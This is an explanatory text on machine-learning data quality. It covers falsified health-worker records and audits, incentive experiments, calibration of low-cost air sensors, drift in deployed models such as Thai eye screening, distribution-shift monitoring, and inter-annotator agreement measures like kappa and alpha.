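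High payments sometimes led to oversampling. Suppose half the farms in a district are near a road and half are remote, and pests affect 10 percent of the farms near the road and 30 percent of the remote ones, so the true rate is 20 percent. A worker who earns a generous fee per farm might visit 80 farms near the road and 20 remote ones, and find pests on 14 percent. Every record could be accurate and repeatable, but the dataset would still misrepresent the district. Developers could correct the estimate by reweighting if the worker had recorded each farm's location.

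### What each group means by good data

Sambasivan and colleagues heard these stories only from developers. For *When is Machine Learning Data Good?* (2022), Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues spoke to people at each stage of public-health data work in India. They interviewed 23 frontline health workers in five states, 13 data stewards (who enter, clean and report the data), and 10 machine learning developers in India, the United States and Singapore. The interviews took place by phone or video between May and August 2020.

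For health workers, a good register is proof that they did their job. They use it to claim payment for each task and to satisfy senior officers who make surprise visits, so one said it should look "tip-top" and complete. They also use it to list people who are due for a visit or a vaccination. Data stewards want complete, legible entries because they have to produce reports for the state. Developers want standardized data with many variables and validated labels to build accurate models.

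A register that satisfies an officer can still be useless to a developer. Stewards said some workers concentrated on the activities that paid best, which left other programs with few records. Stewards also had to deal with several forms for the same person. Developers found clusters of near-perfect values and heights swapped with weights. One developer said the data were so bad that predictions of high-risk pregnancies were "totally off".

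Developers and stewards often blamed lazy or unmotivated workers. The workers described obstacles that a developer would see only as empty fields. Some had colleagues from oppressed castes who said they struggled to get into upper-caste homes. Some places felt safe only at certain hours, and workers didn't want to bother families by returning too often. When women told them about domestic abuse or a partner's drinking, they deliberately memorized it instead of writing it on a form. This makes a dataset on pregnancy risk less faithful, but it protects the women, and better data would not justify pressing workers to reveal what they were told in confidence.

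Neither the health workers nor the stewards got regular feedback on how anyone used their data. For COVID-19 surveys, health workers received $14 a month to visit 100 houses every day, or about half a cent per visit.

Thakkar and colleagues didn't follow records from one group to the next, so the links they draw between a worker's circumstances and a developer's problems are inferences. Charities helped recruit the health workers, and a charity representative joined ten interviews, which may have made some workers reluctant to admit inventing entries. The complaints about "data fudging" came from the stewards.

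Farm data depend on similar work. *The reality behind a machine learning dataset* (Wang, 2022) describes a survey in the Indian state of Bihar that mapped fields for a satellite-image dataset. Survey workers interviewed families, sometimes for more than two hours, then walked around each field with a GPS device in temperatures of at least 35°C. In two months the project covered 7,000 plots and 3,000 families.

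At one house, a coordinator realized during the conversation that the family didn't qualify. The man owned two fields but rented them out because of a knee injury. Checking the GPS points later could not have revealed this, because the boundaries would have been correct. The man also begged the team to ask the government to help with his debts. Wang writes that such families give up time and energy with little expectation of benefiting.

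*Issue #3* (2022), a newsletter from Digital Futures Lab, a group that studies AI in India, describes farmers who are unsure how others use their data and says technology developers often ignore the circumstances of women and lower-caste farmers. In a summary of its research on health and agriculture, the group says private companies often collect data from scratch, which adds intermediaries and chances for error. The group found no clear indication of what health workers and farmers get in return. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

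### Feedback and training

A doctor can easily extend a recording that is two minutes too short while the patient is still there. Software can check each record during entry, for example for its length or a plausible blood pressure, and immediately show the collector what to fix. One Indian developer told Sambasivan and colleagues that live quality indicators had made field partners more conscious of quality, though the study reports no measurements of the change.

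Badly designed checks can make data worse. If a form rejects an empty urine test field, a nurse at a clinic with no bathroom has to invent a result to continue. An option for "not tested", with space for a reason, lets her answer honestly and lets the developers find out about the missing bathroom.

Training can explain what the data are for as well as how to enter them. A patroller who knows that a model reconstructs routes from saved positions will understand why the hourly setting ruins the routes. Health workers in the study by Thakkar and colleagues had two or three training sessions a year, but these covered medicine and program rules. They got no specific instructions for special surveys.

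The *Amplify Initiative* required contributors to complete training. In Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, 259 experts, including nurses, teachers and lawyers, attended workshops and took lessons in the project's app, which then let them write queries likely to provoke a harmful answer from a chatbot. One query repeated a false belief about how to avoid HIV. The app flagged duplicate and irrelevant queries as the experts wrote, and people who knew the language and region later checked the results. Experts could receive money, certificates or credit as authors.

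The 155 experts who contributed to the final set of 8,091 queries wrote about 52 each. The organizers analyzed the queries by language, country and subject, and found that more than 60 percent were in English. The main text reports no comparison with untrained writers and no test of whether the queries provoke harmful answers. The project shows that local experts can produce data on subjects that datasets often lack, such as widow inheritance in Malawi, but not how much the training or the live feedback helped.

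The organizers had trouble recruiting busy senior professionals, and younger ones wrote slightly worse queries. Some participants struggled with ideas such as implicit bias, and the organizers concluded that videos might not be enough to teach these ideas. In Uganda, some participants feared repercussions for writing about sexual orientation, so a shortage of queries on that subject might reflect fear more than a lack of concern.

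### Going back to a random sample

The most direct way to check a record is to visit the household again. A team draws records at random after workers submit them, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will check. An independent auditor then asks whether the visit took place and repeats any measurement that is unlikely to have changed. The share of sampled records that fail is an estimate of the share of bad records in the whole dataset.

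Khan and Mustafi (2026) used this method in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* to check a week of reports from Pakistan's Lady Health Workers, who visit homes and record pregnancies, vaccinations and child health. Auditors could not confirm about 35 percent of the visits. The unconfirmed share rose from about 10 percent on Monday to 27 percent on Wednesday, 56 percent on Friday and 65 percent on Saturday, as the weekly deadline approached. A supervisor who checked only Monday's visits would have badly underestimated the problem. Some of the unconfirmed visits may have been real, because families can forget a visit, but forgetting doesn't easily explain such a steep rise.

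The number of checks needed to find a false report depends on how common false reports are. If 35 percent of a worker's reports are false, ten random checks have a 98.7 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.65¹⁰). If only 5 percent are false, a 95 percent chance requires 59 checks. A small audit can detect widespread invention but can't prove that a worker is honest.

*Implementation and results of an integrated data quality assurance protocol* describes a way to focus checks on error-prone data collectors, used in a trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Supervisors required each collector to produce a perfect sample, and any error meant repeating the audit from the start. After at least six weeks, collectors who met the targets moved to an audit every three months. If each sample had 20 records, a collector with errors in 1 percent of records would pass 82 percent of audits,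 while one with errors in 10 percent would pass only 12 percent.

Comparing paperwork with other paperwork is a cheaper check but a much weaker one. *Evaluation of a novel approach to community health care delivery*, a study in Madagascar, reports that patient forms, registers and monthly reports agreed 90.8 percent of the time in an area where nearly all health workers had supervision twice a month, and almost as often (89.5 percent) in areas where supervision was less frequent. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the records were true, since a worker could copy an invented visit correctly into all three documents.

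### Detecting invented records with statistics

When repeat visits are too expensive, a team can look for suspicious patterns in the records, often with anomaly detection, which searches for records that differ from the rest. This failed in Rajasthan, probably because poor records were so common that they didn't stand out. The charity had also used fixed rules, such as flagging a nurse if 70 percent of the blood pressures from a camp were identical. But every nurse broke at least one rule and none broke them all, so the rules couldn't separate careful nurses from careless ones.

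Karunasena and colleagues instead compared the nurses with each other. For each of 66 nurses with enough data, they calculated 11 percentages every month. Five measured known shortcuts, such as the share of blood pressures that were exactly 120/80 or 110/70. Six measured contradictions, such as recording "no equipment available" for some patients but fetal heart rates for others.

They turned each percentage into a number from 0 to 1 according to where it fell among all the nurses' earlier months. For example, a nurse whose share of stock blood pressures was higher than in 90 percent of those months would get about 0.9. Her overall score was

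√(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₁²),

which runs from 0 to about 3.3. A high score means that her records look careless compared with those of nurses working in similar conditions.

Monitors from the charity then watched nurses at work for a week each. Their verdicts matched the tool's in 24 of 36 cases, or 67 percent. Random guessing with the same mix of verdicts would have matched about half the time. In another six cases, the tool flagged a nurse whom the monitors had judged diligent, but her records from that week showed signs of carelessness. Karunasena and colleagues count these cases as successes, for a success rate of about 84 percent. The 67 percent figure is safer, because the evidence for the six extra cases came from the same kind of records the tool used.

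The tool could not detect a nurse who filled in urine results from experience without doing the test. Comparing nurses with each other also fails if all of them invent urine results, because none will stand out. A nurse who knows the rules can also vary her invented numbers, and the charity keeps most of its rules confidential. Sometimes an odd pattern is innocent. The monitors found that hemoglobin readings came in steps of two because the test's color strips were hard to read, so the researchers changed their rule for hemoglobin.

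These scores are therefore better for deciding whom to visit than for deciding who is guilty. Visits can also improve detection by providing confirmed examples of true and false records, which the Rajasthan team lacked. The Gates Foundation's *Using Data-Driven Algorithms to Detect False Data Entries* describes a project in Pakistan that plans to get such examples by auditing 2,000 vaccination records in the field before applying machine learning.

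### An experiment with pay

Paying for each reported visit seems likely to encourage workers to invent visits. Khan and Mustafi tested this with 175 health workers who tended to put off effort. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups with the same expected payment for the week, about 500 Pakistani rupees. One group got the usual flat bonus for submitting a report, another got a constant rate for each reported visit, and the third got a higher rate for visits in the first three days than in the last three.

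Paying per visit reduced false reporting. Late in the week, 56 percent of reports were false under the flat bonus, compared with 42 percent (in the brief's summary) or 45 percent (in its main text) under the constant rate. The figure was about 41 percent under the early-week rate, although the constant rate produced the larger drop according to the brief. Estimated true visits per worker rose from about 26 to 30 with the constant rate and to 28 with the early-week rate.

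This contradicts the simple view that payment per task causes fabrication. But the experiment lasted one week and included only workers who tended to procrastinate. Over several months, workers might learn that faking a visit pays as much as making one. Even with the new payments, about two in five late-week reports were false.

A safer plan might combine a decent fixed wage with a bonus for records that pass a random check. It could also cap the number of visits that count in each area, so that nobody earns more by returning to the easiest houses. The experiment didn't test these features.

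### Whether closer checking is fair

Many of the people these systems would check earn very little. India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are officially volunteers. They receive 2,000 rupees a month plus payments for particular tasks, according to Ideas for India's *Is digitalisation a double-edged sword for workers in India’s public healthcare system?*, which summarizes research in four states. In *From Care Labor to Data Labor* (Goswami, 2025), a union leader in the state of Haryana says ASHAs have "as many apps as there are diseases". New Lines Magazine's *India’s Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women* reports that many update records late into the night and pay for their own phones and data.

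More checks could add unpaid work and suspicion to these jobs. In 2021 Haryana introduced a mandatory app that tracked ASHAs' locations, then withdrew it after the workers organized against it. Households can also get tired of repeated visits. *Engage Less, Provide More* (Majidulla, 2025) reports that frequent vaccination visits and data collection in parts of Pakistan increased mistrust and resistance to the polio vaccine. An audit that adds another household visit could therefore harm the program whose data it is checking.

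But leaving false records alone is unfair to patients, since health officials use them to plan vaccine drives and medicine stocks. A small random audit is less intrusive than constant location tracking, and a team can use the results to fix equipment and workloads. Karunasena and colleagues planned to encourage low-scoring nurses through messages and personal contact, without punishing them. The nurses would still have to trust that their employer wouldn't later use the scores against them. Thakkar and colleagues argue that developers and the organizations that supply the data should answer for a model's results. They also argue that data collectors should be able to hold their superiors accountable for giving feedback.

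Collectors are also more likely to take care with data that help them. In Rajasthan, an app shows ASHAs when children's vaccinations are due, and one ASHA said it had made the work much easier. These reminders give ASHAs a reason to enter vaccination dates correctly, though not necessarily blood pressures. Cutting duplicate entry would save time and remove a source of conflicting records. In Haryana, poor connections and faulty apps forced many ASHAs to keep paper records as well as digital ones. But a state can stop using paper records only where the app works, and Ideas for India reports that poor connections make digital tools ineffective in remote parts of Meghalaya.

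The strongest practical reason to give collectors a say in design is that they know things the designers don't. Before a form's designers added a field for urine results, a nurse could have told them that her camp had no bathroom.

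## Instruments and conditions that change

A nurse can follow every instruction and still record bad data if her camera no longer focuses as it did when the developers trained their model. Sambasivan and colleagues call drift hardware, environmental or human, depending on whether it starts in an instrument, its surroundings or people's behavior. The resulting failures can take two to three years to appear.

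### Cameras, landscapes and habits

Three quarters of the practitioners relied on hardware to capture data. Two who worked on road safety in India said that even a slight movement of a traffic camera could make their system miss violations. If a camera turns by two degrees, its view shifts about a meter to one side at a distance of 30 meters. Software that checks a fixed part of the picture for cars crossing a stop line may then be checking the wrong piece of road.

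Dirt and blur can also cause model errors. One participant in Indian healthcare said that a drop of oil or water can blur a slide, and that a model may then misclassify the blur as cancer. Another blamed errors on eye-screening equipment that had not had its yearly service. A team measuring water use could not easily tell when its sensors drifted, because it had dug into the ground and cut into pipes to install them.

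Environmental drift can occur even when every instrument works properly. An American team looked for landslides by comparing earlier and later images. New houses, new roads, growing plants and clouds also changed the images, and the model misclassified these changes as landslides. The model has to be trained on examples of new houses labeled "no landslide", since servicing the camera wouldn't help.

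Human drift comes from changes in what people do or in the rules they follow. A participant in American healthcare said that a model of the COVID-19 pandemic needed completely different assumptions on day 100 than on day 1, because the pandemic and people's responses to it kept changing. Another American researcher recalled a medication-tracking system for older adults that stopped receiving data from one user, who turned out to have died. The researcher worried that a gap in someone's mental health data might be the best warning that the person was getting worse, and a program that deletes incomplete records would remove that warning.

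### Calibrating a cheap air sensor

AirQo, a group at Makerere University in Kampala, builds low-cost monitors that measure PM2.5 in African cities. These particles, less than 2.5 micrometers across, contribute to strokes, heart disease and lung disease. According to Bainomugisha, Ssematimba and colleagues (2023), in *AirQo sensor kit*, the parts for one monitor cost about $76, while a conventional monitoring station costs $50,000 to $250,000 to set up. The AirQo monitor shines a laser through the air and estimates the mass of the particles from the light they scatter. In damp air, particles absorb water and scatter more light, so the monitor tends to read too high.

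Calibration means finding a rule that converts one instrument's readings into those a more trusted instrument would give. To calibrate a cheap sensor, a team places it beside a reference instrument, records both for some time, fits the rule to the paired readings, and then applies the rule where there is no reference.

Adong, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2022), in *Applying machine learning for large scale field calibration*, compared a cheap AirQo device with a reference monitor at a university site in Kampala between July 2020 and March 2021. They collected 4,734 hourly pairs of readings. The AirQo device averaged 51.3 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³) and the reference monitor 37.8, so the AirQo device read 36 percent too high on average.

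Adong and colleagues measured the error as the square root of the average squared hourly difference from the reference, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The raw readings had an error of 18.6 µg/m³. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, reduced it to 10.4 using the raw reading, temperature and humidity. The error fell to 7.2 when the model also used readings of larger particles, the disagreement between each device's two sensors, the month and the hour. Two reference instruments side by side differed by 6.2, so the corrected device agreed with the reference almost as well as a second reference did.

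The 7.2 figure is probably too favorable. Adong and colleagues chose the test hours at random from the same months as the training hours, and air usually changes little from one hour to the next. On three other AirQo devices at the same site, the error after correction was between 13.7 and 15.9. Part of the increase came from sudden peaks in pollution. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a level higher than the highest in that data. The correction may therefore fail in the dirtiest hours, when people most need a warning.

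A much simpler formula can work too. Le, Checkley and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of low-cost sensor data for ambient PM2.5 monitoring*, used monitors made by the American company PurpleAir, which contain the same model of sensor as AirQo's. They placed one beside a near-reference instrument in the Ugandan town of Kalisizo for about a year and obtained

corrected reading = 2.93 + 0.499 × raw reading − 0.0675 × relative humidity in percent.

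A raw reading of 60 at 80 percent humidity becomes 2.93 + 29.94 − 5.40, or about 27.5. At 50 percent humidity it becomes 29.5. Most of the correction comes from halving the reading, and humidity has a small effect. Le and colleagues also tried replacing humidity with temperature, which worked almost as well, and combining the two, which was no better.

They tested the formula on the last fifth of the period, which is fairer than testing it on random hours. But before splitting the data, they removed the 295 hours (about 4 percent) that fitted a preliminary formula worst, so the test left out some of the hardest cases.

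### Moving a correction to another place

The table shows how much the benefit of a correction depends on where the researchers tested it:

| Study | Test | Raw error (µg/m³) | Corrected error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adong and colleagues | Same device, random hours | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| | Three other devices, same site | 16.5–20.3 | 13.7–15.9 |
| | Two devices at a second Kampala site | 11.3–13.5 | 5.1–5.7 |
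| Le and colleagues | Same device in Kalisizo, later months | 20.4 | 3.8 |
| | Another device, in Kampala | 18.4 | 10.1 |

AirQo's correction did well at the second site, although that test lasted only 12 days. The formula from Kalisizo did much worse in Kampala. The sensor there read 9.2 µg/m³ too high on average before correction and 5.3 µg/m³ too low afterwards. The typical error fell by almost half, but a health official using the corrected readings would underestimate the pollution. Power cuts and connection problems limited this test to two weeks of data.

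A reference monitor can also be wrong. Kampala had two reference monitors for PM2.5, about 4.5 kilometers apart, and the one at the US Embassy consistently read nearly 20 µg/m³ higher than AirQo's. The embassy is near busy roads, which could explain some of the gap, but Le and colleagues suspected a substantial measurement bias and excluded the embassy's data. If AirQo's monitor was the faulty one and read 20 µg/m³ too low, the corrected sensor read about 25 µg/m³ too low instead of 5.

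Moving a reference monitor around a city to check every sensor is difficult. In Kampala, researchers instead put cheap sensors on motorcycle taxis, whose drivers could park next to the fixed sensors. *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (2022), which describes the method, reports an error of about 15 µg/m³ for ten-minute averages. However, errors build up from one comparison to the next. If the taxi's sensor is off by about 10 µg/m³ against the reference, and the fixed sensor is off by another 10 against the taxi's, the combined error is typically √(10² + 10²), or about 14.

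### How quickly a correction goes out of date

A correction describes a sensor as it was during calibration. deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors*, examined 11,932 PurpleAir monitors in the United States. Each monitor contains two identical sensors, and the researchers flagged each hour in which the two disagreed too much. The share of flagged hours rose to about 4 percent after four years. About 2 percent of the monitors were permanently degraded, and the largest share of these was in hot, humid areas. Sensors in Uganda may face a similar risk, because humidity there averaged 78.5 percent during AirQo's calibration.

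Two sensors can also age together and continue to agree, so deSouza and colleagues compared 151 outdoor monitors with official instruments within 50 meters. The monitors' corrected readings fell by an average of only 0.12 µg/m³ a year relative to the official ones, but the bias grew sharply after three and a half years.

Damage can show earlier. Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026), in *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments*, brought back five monitors after about a year outdoors in Philadelphia. With a standard US correction, the error was 1.35 µg/m³ for new monitors, which read 0.67 too high on average, and 2.15 for the old ones, which read 1.19 too low. The old monitors' raw readings were still too high, but by less than when new, so the standard correction lowered them too far. Five monitors over 11 days can't give a precise rate of decay, and some of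 the new monitors' readings came from the previous summer, but the downward shift matches the direction deSouza and colleagues found.

In *Recalibration of low-cost O3 and PM2.5 sensors*, Gäbel and Hertig (2026) tested several recalibration schedules over a year in Augsburg, Germany, and found that a monthly one worked best. They also note that most of the recent long-term field campaigns report no plan for recalibrating their sensors. A month isn't necessarily the right interval in Kampala, because the study used only two sensor boxes, of a different make, in a German climate.

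Monthly recalibration would also be hard for AirQo. If each of its 120 or so devices spent one week a month beside a reference monitor, a quarter of the network would always be away from its usual site. A team could instead leave a few devices beside the reference permanently and use their readings to update the formula for all the others. This would correct for a change of season, which affects every device, but not for dust that clogs one of them. Adong and colleagues planned seasonal recalibration, and the Clean Air Fund, a charity, describes AirQo models that periodically adjust raw readings toward the reference.

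### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also fail on its first day in a clinic if conditions there differ from what its developers expected. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Previously, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take weeks. The model could give a result within minutes.

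In the first six months, however, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs for failing to meet its image-quality standard. Few clinics had a room that staff could fully darken, and in a bright room the pupil stays small and lets less light into the camera. The system also rejected some pictures with a little blur or a dark patch, even when a nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The standard required better photographs than a busy clinic could routinely produce, even with nothing broken.

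The study's rules required patients with rejected photographs to see an eye specialist at a hospital, even if they showed no sign of disease. Some had to make a long trip and take a day off work. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and slow internet connections added to the wait. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a change to the procedure in which a specialist would first review a rejected photograph together with the patient's records, to reduce unnecessary trips.

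Refusing to judge a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but it can make accuracy figures misleading. If a model rejects 21 percent of photographs and judges 95 percent of the rest correctly, only 75 percent of all photographs get a correct answer (0.79 × 0.95). Teams should report the share of rejected photographs next to the accuracy.

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, so it could work well in a national screening program. It referred 31.5 percent of patients, but this figure combines those with eye disease, poor eyesight or photographs it could not grade. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, says important questions remain about the benefits for care, such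 as whether instant results make patients more likely to keep hospital appointments.

### Rules for live data

The simplest protection against drift is to test each record as it arrives. Format rules check that a photograph has a date and the right dimensions, or that a blood pressure reading has two numbers. Range rules reject impossible values. For example, deSouza and colleagues removed records with a temperature of 100°C or more, or with humidity above 99 percent. These rules are easy to apply and catch many broken instruments.

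But a wrong value can fall within the allowed range. If a weather station switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a reading of 68 becomes 20, and both would pass the temperature rule. A range rule can also discard readings of real conditions. In Kampala, humidity reached 99 percent during the calibration, so a slightly stricter limit would have removed the most humid hours, when cheap sensors need the most correction.

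Comparing instruments with each other catches some of the faults that range rules miss. Le and colleagues dropped an hour of data if a monitor's two sensors differed by both more than 70 percent and more than 5 µg/m³, which removed 1.1 percent of the hours. AirQo also compares new devices from the same batch. In one batch of six, five devices correlated almost perfectly with each other (at least 0.98), but the sixth had correlations of only 0.65 to 0.79 with the others, so the team held it back for further checks.

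Software can run these checks automatically. *Design and Evaluation of a Scalable Data Pipeline for AI-Driven Air Quality* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and colleagues, 2025) describes AirQo's system for processing sensor data from African cities, both as the data arrive and in batches. Checks on arriving data can alert a technician the same day, while checks on batches can reveal changes too slow to show in a single reading. Only a few of the practitioners in the 2020 interviews consistently monitored their data sources. They often did this by looking at individual examples, and they treated a drop in the model's performance as a sign that something had changed.

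### Comparing old and new distributions

When every record passes the rules, the mix of records may still have changed. The population stability index, which lenders commonly use to monitor loan applicants, puts a number on the change. A team sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of the live data, p, with its share of the training data, q:

index = sum over the groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

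For example, half of the patients in a training set may be under 60 and half 60 or older, while the live data are 70 percent under 60 and 30 percent older:

- under 60: (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.067
- 60 or older: (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.102

The index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. These limits don't measure harm. If the model works equally well for both age groups, a change of this size doesn't affect its accuracy.

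Small samples can cause false alarms. With k groups and n live cases, chance produces an average index of about (k − 1) / n when the training set is very large. A clinic that sorts 50 patients into ten age groups should expect an index of about 9 / 50 = 0.18 even if nothing has changed. With 5,000 patients, the expected index is about 0.002.

Combining data from many sites can hide a change at one of them. Suppose ten clinics of equal size all start with half their patients under 60, and the share at one clinic rises to 70 percent. The overall share rises only to 52 percent, and the index is 0.0016, too low to prompt an investigation. The team needs to calculate the index for each clinic, over a period long enough to include a reasonable number of patients.

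### When the inputs look the same

The index compares inputs, so it can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. For example, a model might screen 1,000 people for a virus by flagging the 400 who have a cough. At first, 120 of those 400 are infected, as are 12 of the other 600, so the model finds 120 of 132 cases, or 91 percent.

A year later, a new variant often causes no cough, and an ordinary cold is going around. As before, 400 of 1,000 people have a cough, but now only 40 of them have the virus, as do 92 of the other 600. The model finds 40 of 132 cases, or 30 percent. The index is zero because the share of people with a cough hasn't changed. The model also flags as many people as before, so monitoring its outputs would not help either.

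Somebody has to test people again to discover the failure. In an audit with fresh labels, a team draws a random sample of live cases, obtains a reliable answer for each and compares it with the model's output. The sample must include people the model did not flag. If the team tests 200 unflagged people, it should find about 4 infections in the first year and about 31 in the second.

Audits are more expensive than automatic checks, and a small sample can easily miss rare errors, such as false reports by health workers. Labels can also arrive late. For example, a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, teams can use distribution tests to decide where to look first, but a test that detects no change does not justify skipping the audit.

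In the larger Thai study, regional retina specialists reviewed every photograph as a safety measure. This is the strongest form of audit, but a program that always needs it saves the specialists little time. A program could save more of their time by having them review every photograph in the first weeks at a new clinic, then a random sample, with a return to full review after a new camera or a change in the software. For air sensors, readings from a freshly calibrated instrument brought to the site serve the same purpose as new labels.

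### Adding noise on purpose

Clean training data make it easier for a model to learn what a disease looks like, but the model can then perform poorly on images with dust or blur. For this reason, a few practitioners in the 2020 interviews degraded images on purpose. One who worked on eye disease said this often lowered the quality of the dataset but made the model more robust.

Adding noise to training data works when the noise resembles what occurs in the field and leaves the evidence visible. A speck of dust in the corner of a photograph doesn't hide damage in the center, so a model can learn to ignore the speck. Added noise can also weaken a misleading correlation. If 90 of the 100 blurred slides in a training set show cancer, a model may learn to treat blur as a sign of cancer. Adding 400 blurred copies of cancerous slides and 400 of healthy ones lowers the share of blurred slides that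 show cancer from 90 to 54 percent, so blur no longer helps much in predicting the label.

Noise does harm when it destroys the evidence for the label. If blurring a photograph of an eye removes the only small spot of bleeding, but the blurred copy keeps the label "disease", the model can get the answer right only by memorizing the photograph or using some other clue, such as the type of camera. It may then give confident answers about photographs that no doctor could judge. The right response to such a photograph is to reject it and take another.

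Robustness can also hide a failing instrument. The clinic model in the earlier example was right on 95 percent of clear photographs and 60 percent of blurred ones. If training with blurred copies changed these figures to 94 and 80 percent, accuracy in villages where 30 percent of photographs are blurred would rise from 84.5 to 89.8 percent.

If a worn lens raises the share of blurred photographs to 60 percent, the original model's accuracy falls by 10.5 points, to 74 percent, and the robust model's falls by 4.2 points, to 85.6 percent. A team that investigates any fall of five points or more would notice the problem with the original model but miss it with the robust one. The robust model is still better for patients, but the team should measure each photograph's sharpness before the model processes it, and send a technician when a clinic's photographs start to get worse.

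## Measuring how consistent labels are

Two eye doctors can label the same sharp photograph differently. To find out how often this happens, a team has to collect some of its labels more than once. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between annotators in one project. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) describes two other checks. Intra-rater reliability is one annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers. Cross-replication reliability is the agreement between the annotators in one collection and those in a repeat of it, perhaps in another country or with different instructions.

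### Agreeing with oneself

*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes measuring both how often doctors agree with each other and how often each doctor gives the same answer when asked again later, then interpreting the two together. When doctors repeat their own answers but contradict each other, they are probably using different criteria. One may count a single tiny bleed as disease, while the other requires several. A clearer definition of the disease might resolve the disagreement. When doctors also contradict themselves, the photographs are probably ambiguous or hard to judge, and a better camera may help more than a clearer definition.

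Annotators can also agree with each other while their own answers change over time, which the paper takes as a sign of systematic error. This can happen when something shifts everybody's answers at once. For example, if a clinic replaces its monitors with darker ones, all its doctors may start to miss the same faint spots.

A team can check a doctor's consistency by putting 100 photographs the doctor has already labeled back into the queue a few weeks later, without marking them as repeats. If the doctor remembers some of them, the agreement between the old and new labels will overstate the doctor's consistency.

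### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors each label the same 1,000 photographs:

| | Doctor B: disease | Doctor B: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: disease | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Doctor A: healthy | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 photographs, or 96 percent. But most eyes are healthy, so the doctors would often agree by chance. Suppose each doctor assigned 50 "disease" labels and 950 "healthy" ones at random. On average, both would choose "disease" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the photographs and "healthy" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent, so they would agree on 90.5 percent.

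Chance therefore leaves only 9.5 percentage points of agreement to gain, and the doctors gained 5.5 of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the amount of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, describes it as essential to report a confidence interval as well. For these 1,000 photographs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.70.

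### Rare conditions

Kappa depends on both how accurate the doctors are and how common the disease is. Suppose two doctors each catch 90 percent of diseased eyes and correctly clear 95 percent of healthy ones, and their mistakes are independent. In a hospital where half of the eyes are diseased, they agree on 86 percent of photographs and kappa is 0.72. In a screening program where 2 percent are diseased, the same doctors agree on 90 percent, but kappa is only 0.23.

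Researchers call this the kappa paradox. Wong and colleagues point out that many high-stakes judgments concern rare events, such as disease and fraud, so the paradox often arises in them. But the low kappa still reflects a real problem with the labels. In the screening program, only 27 percent of the eyes that a doctor flags are diseased, compared with about 95 percent in the hospital, so most of the program's "disease" labels are false alarms.

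Other measures avoid the drop. One is Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and which James describes as more stable when labels are unbalanced. For the 1,000 photographs in the table, AC1 is 0.96, compared with a kappa of 0.58. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can make the same labels look excellent or mediocre. The team would tell readers more by also reporting that when one doctor flagged an eye, the other agreed 60 percent of the time. This figure needs no correction for chance and is useful to anyone who plans to train a model to find the disease.

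Kappa is also sensitive to bias, a difference in how often the two annotators use each label (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004, *The Kappa Statistic*). Say two doctors agree on 600 of 1,000 photographs, 300 diseased and 300 healthy, and disagree on the other 400. If each doctor flags 200 of those 400 as diseased, kappa is 0.20. If doctor A flags all 400 and doctor B flags none, kappa rises to 0.31, because doctors with such different habits would agree less often by chance. The second situation is arguably worse, since a model can learn one doctor's habit of flagging too much.

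### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who have both labeled everything. Crowd projects seldom look like that. Fifty people may each label a different handful of images, and some images end up with two labels and others with seven. Fleiss's kappa allows more annotators but requires the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't. It is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

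The observed disagreement comes from comparing every pair of labels on the same image. An image with only one label has no pairs, so it is excluded. The expected disagreement comes from pooling all the labels and comparing pairs regardless of image. For the two doctors in the table, the observed disagreement is 0.04 and the expected disagreement is 0.095, so alpha is 0.58.

For two annotators with no missing labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are nearly equivalent if one uses each label as often as the other does, but not otherwise. James describes them as equivalent without this condition. In the example of the doctor who flags 400 extra eyes, alpha stays at 0.20 while kappa rises to 0.31, because alpha doesn't account for who gave which label.

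Alpha is also useful for ordered categories, such as disease stages from 0 to 4, because it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Suppose two doctors use all five stages equally often and disagree on 20 of 100 photographs. If alpha treats the stages as unordered categories, it is 0.75 no matter how far apart the answers are. If it weights each disagreement by the square of the distance, it is about 0.95 when the doctors are always one stage apart and about 0.55 when they are always three apart. The weighted figure is the better guide because a patient whom one doctor rates 1 and another rates 4 could get very different treatment from each. A weighted version of kappa does the same for two annotators.

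### What averaging adds

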